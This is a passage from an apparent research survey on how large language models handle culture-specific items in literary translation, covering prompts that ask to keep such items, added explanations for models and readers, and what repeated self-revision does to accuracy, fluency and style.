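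A brief therefore suits a user who wants domestication better than one who wants to protect the source. A user could also ask the model to "keep the names of instruments, dishes and games, and explain each briefly where a reader in Spain would be lost." There seem to be no published tests that make such a request and count what survives. CanMT tested similar strategy prompts, but only for general closeness to the source or general adaptation. Asking for several versions, as Verbalized Sampling does, would at least let the user see the alternatives.

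### Explaining an item to the model or the reader

A model can't explain an item without information about what it means. *YRC-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Classical Chinese records of the Yellow River, which are full of old official titles, tools and river-worship ceremonies. When the prompt asked only for a translation, the models tended to domesticate these items too much or drop them. They kept the items much more often when the prompt also included an explanation in modern Chinese written by specialists.

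The explanation added information without changing the model's training, so preference training can't be the only reason for the original losses. However, the measured benefit may be inflated, because the benchmark's human translators had worked from the same modern explanations. A model given one was therefore more likely to match their wording.

Models' own explanations were less reliable. When a model paraphrased the Classical Chinese before translating it, overall translation quality improved only slightly and inconsistently. If the model misunderstood a title, the mistake carried over into the translation.

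The model received these explanations, but readers of the translation never saw them. A reader who sees an old Chinese title without an explanation may learn only that the text is foreign, yet the retention score counts this as a success. The score needs to be paired with a test of whether readers understood the item, ideally with both Chinese and foreign readers helping to judge.

Adding a short explanation can make a cultural detail clear to readers without replacing it. *PETra* (2025), a collection of translations with added cultural explanations, includes "120 miles (193 km)", which keeps the original unit, but also changes such as "1 mile" to "1.6km", which remove it. Keeping the miles would suit a travel book about America, but a user who wants the text to read as if written locally would probably prefer kilometres alone.

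Models sometimes add explanations without being asked. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes a model that translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian and changed "Al's" to "Al's shop", which makes the reference clear. A human translator would have considered the genre and the audience before adding this, but the model didn't. Translating a novel this way could fill it with explanations.

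A gloss can also be wrong or contain a term that needs explaining. *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation* (2023) describes a generated explanation that was incorrect and introduced another difficult term. If a human translator mentioned the Dreyfus affair to explain something else, they might add that it was a French political scandal.

Some workflows make the model explicitly consider how to handle an image. In *Better Literary Translation*, the prompt for the model that preserves literary effects tells it to decide whether to keep an image literally, adapt it or spell out its meaning. The prompt also requires the image to be understandable in the audience culture, which could favour adaptation. Recording each decision would show how often the model kept the image and let users change decisions they disliked.

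### Repeated revision

Another common remedy is to have a model revise its own translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models, seven language pairs and up to four rounds of revision. The most reliable method was to translate a long passage as a whole and then revise it sentence by sentence, with a simple request to improve it.

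Professional translators assessed more than a million words from four of the models. The table shows how the models' scores changed after revision with the simple request.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Fluency and style improved for every model, but accuracy improved only for the one with the weakest first drafts. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions, translators who had a preference nearly always found the revision more fluent. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones.

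The models revised less selectively than a careful editor would. Sentence-by-sentence revision typically changed a quarter or more of the words, and the changes weren't concentrated where DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty about its first draft had been highest. After four rounds, its revised text had become about 6% more probable per token when the model scored the translation alone, but about 16% less probable when the model was also given the source.

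Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text toward the kind of writing the model prefers. The fall in probability doesn't prove that meaning was lost, because models given a source text can also assign higher probability to overly literal wording, as they did in the Swedish study. Still, one would expect this pattern if revision domesticated the wording. That would suit a user who wants smooth, familiar prose. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether preference training causes this shift.

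It also didn't count culture-specific items or compare revised texts with one another. Researchers could measure narrowing by having one model revise several human translations of the same novel and checking whether the translations become more alike.

Accuracy depends somewhat on what the reviser sees and is told to do. According to an automatic judge, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when it revised without seeing the source, compared with 0.2 points for the simple request. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point when the prompt told the model to focus on it, but fluency improved less. Someone translating a Chinese novel could also list the pipas, proverbs and forms of address before revision and check afterwards that they are still there.
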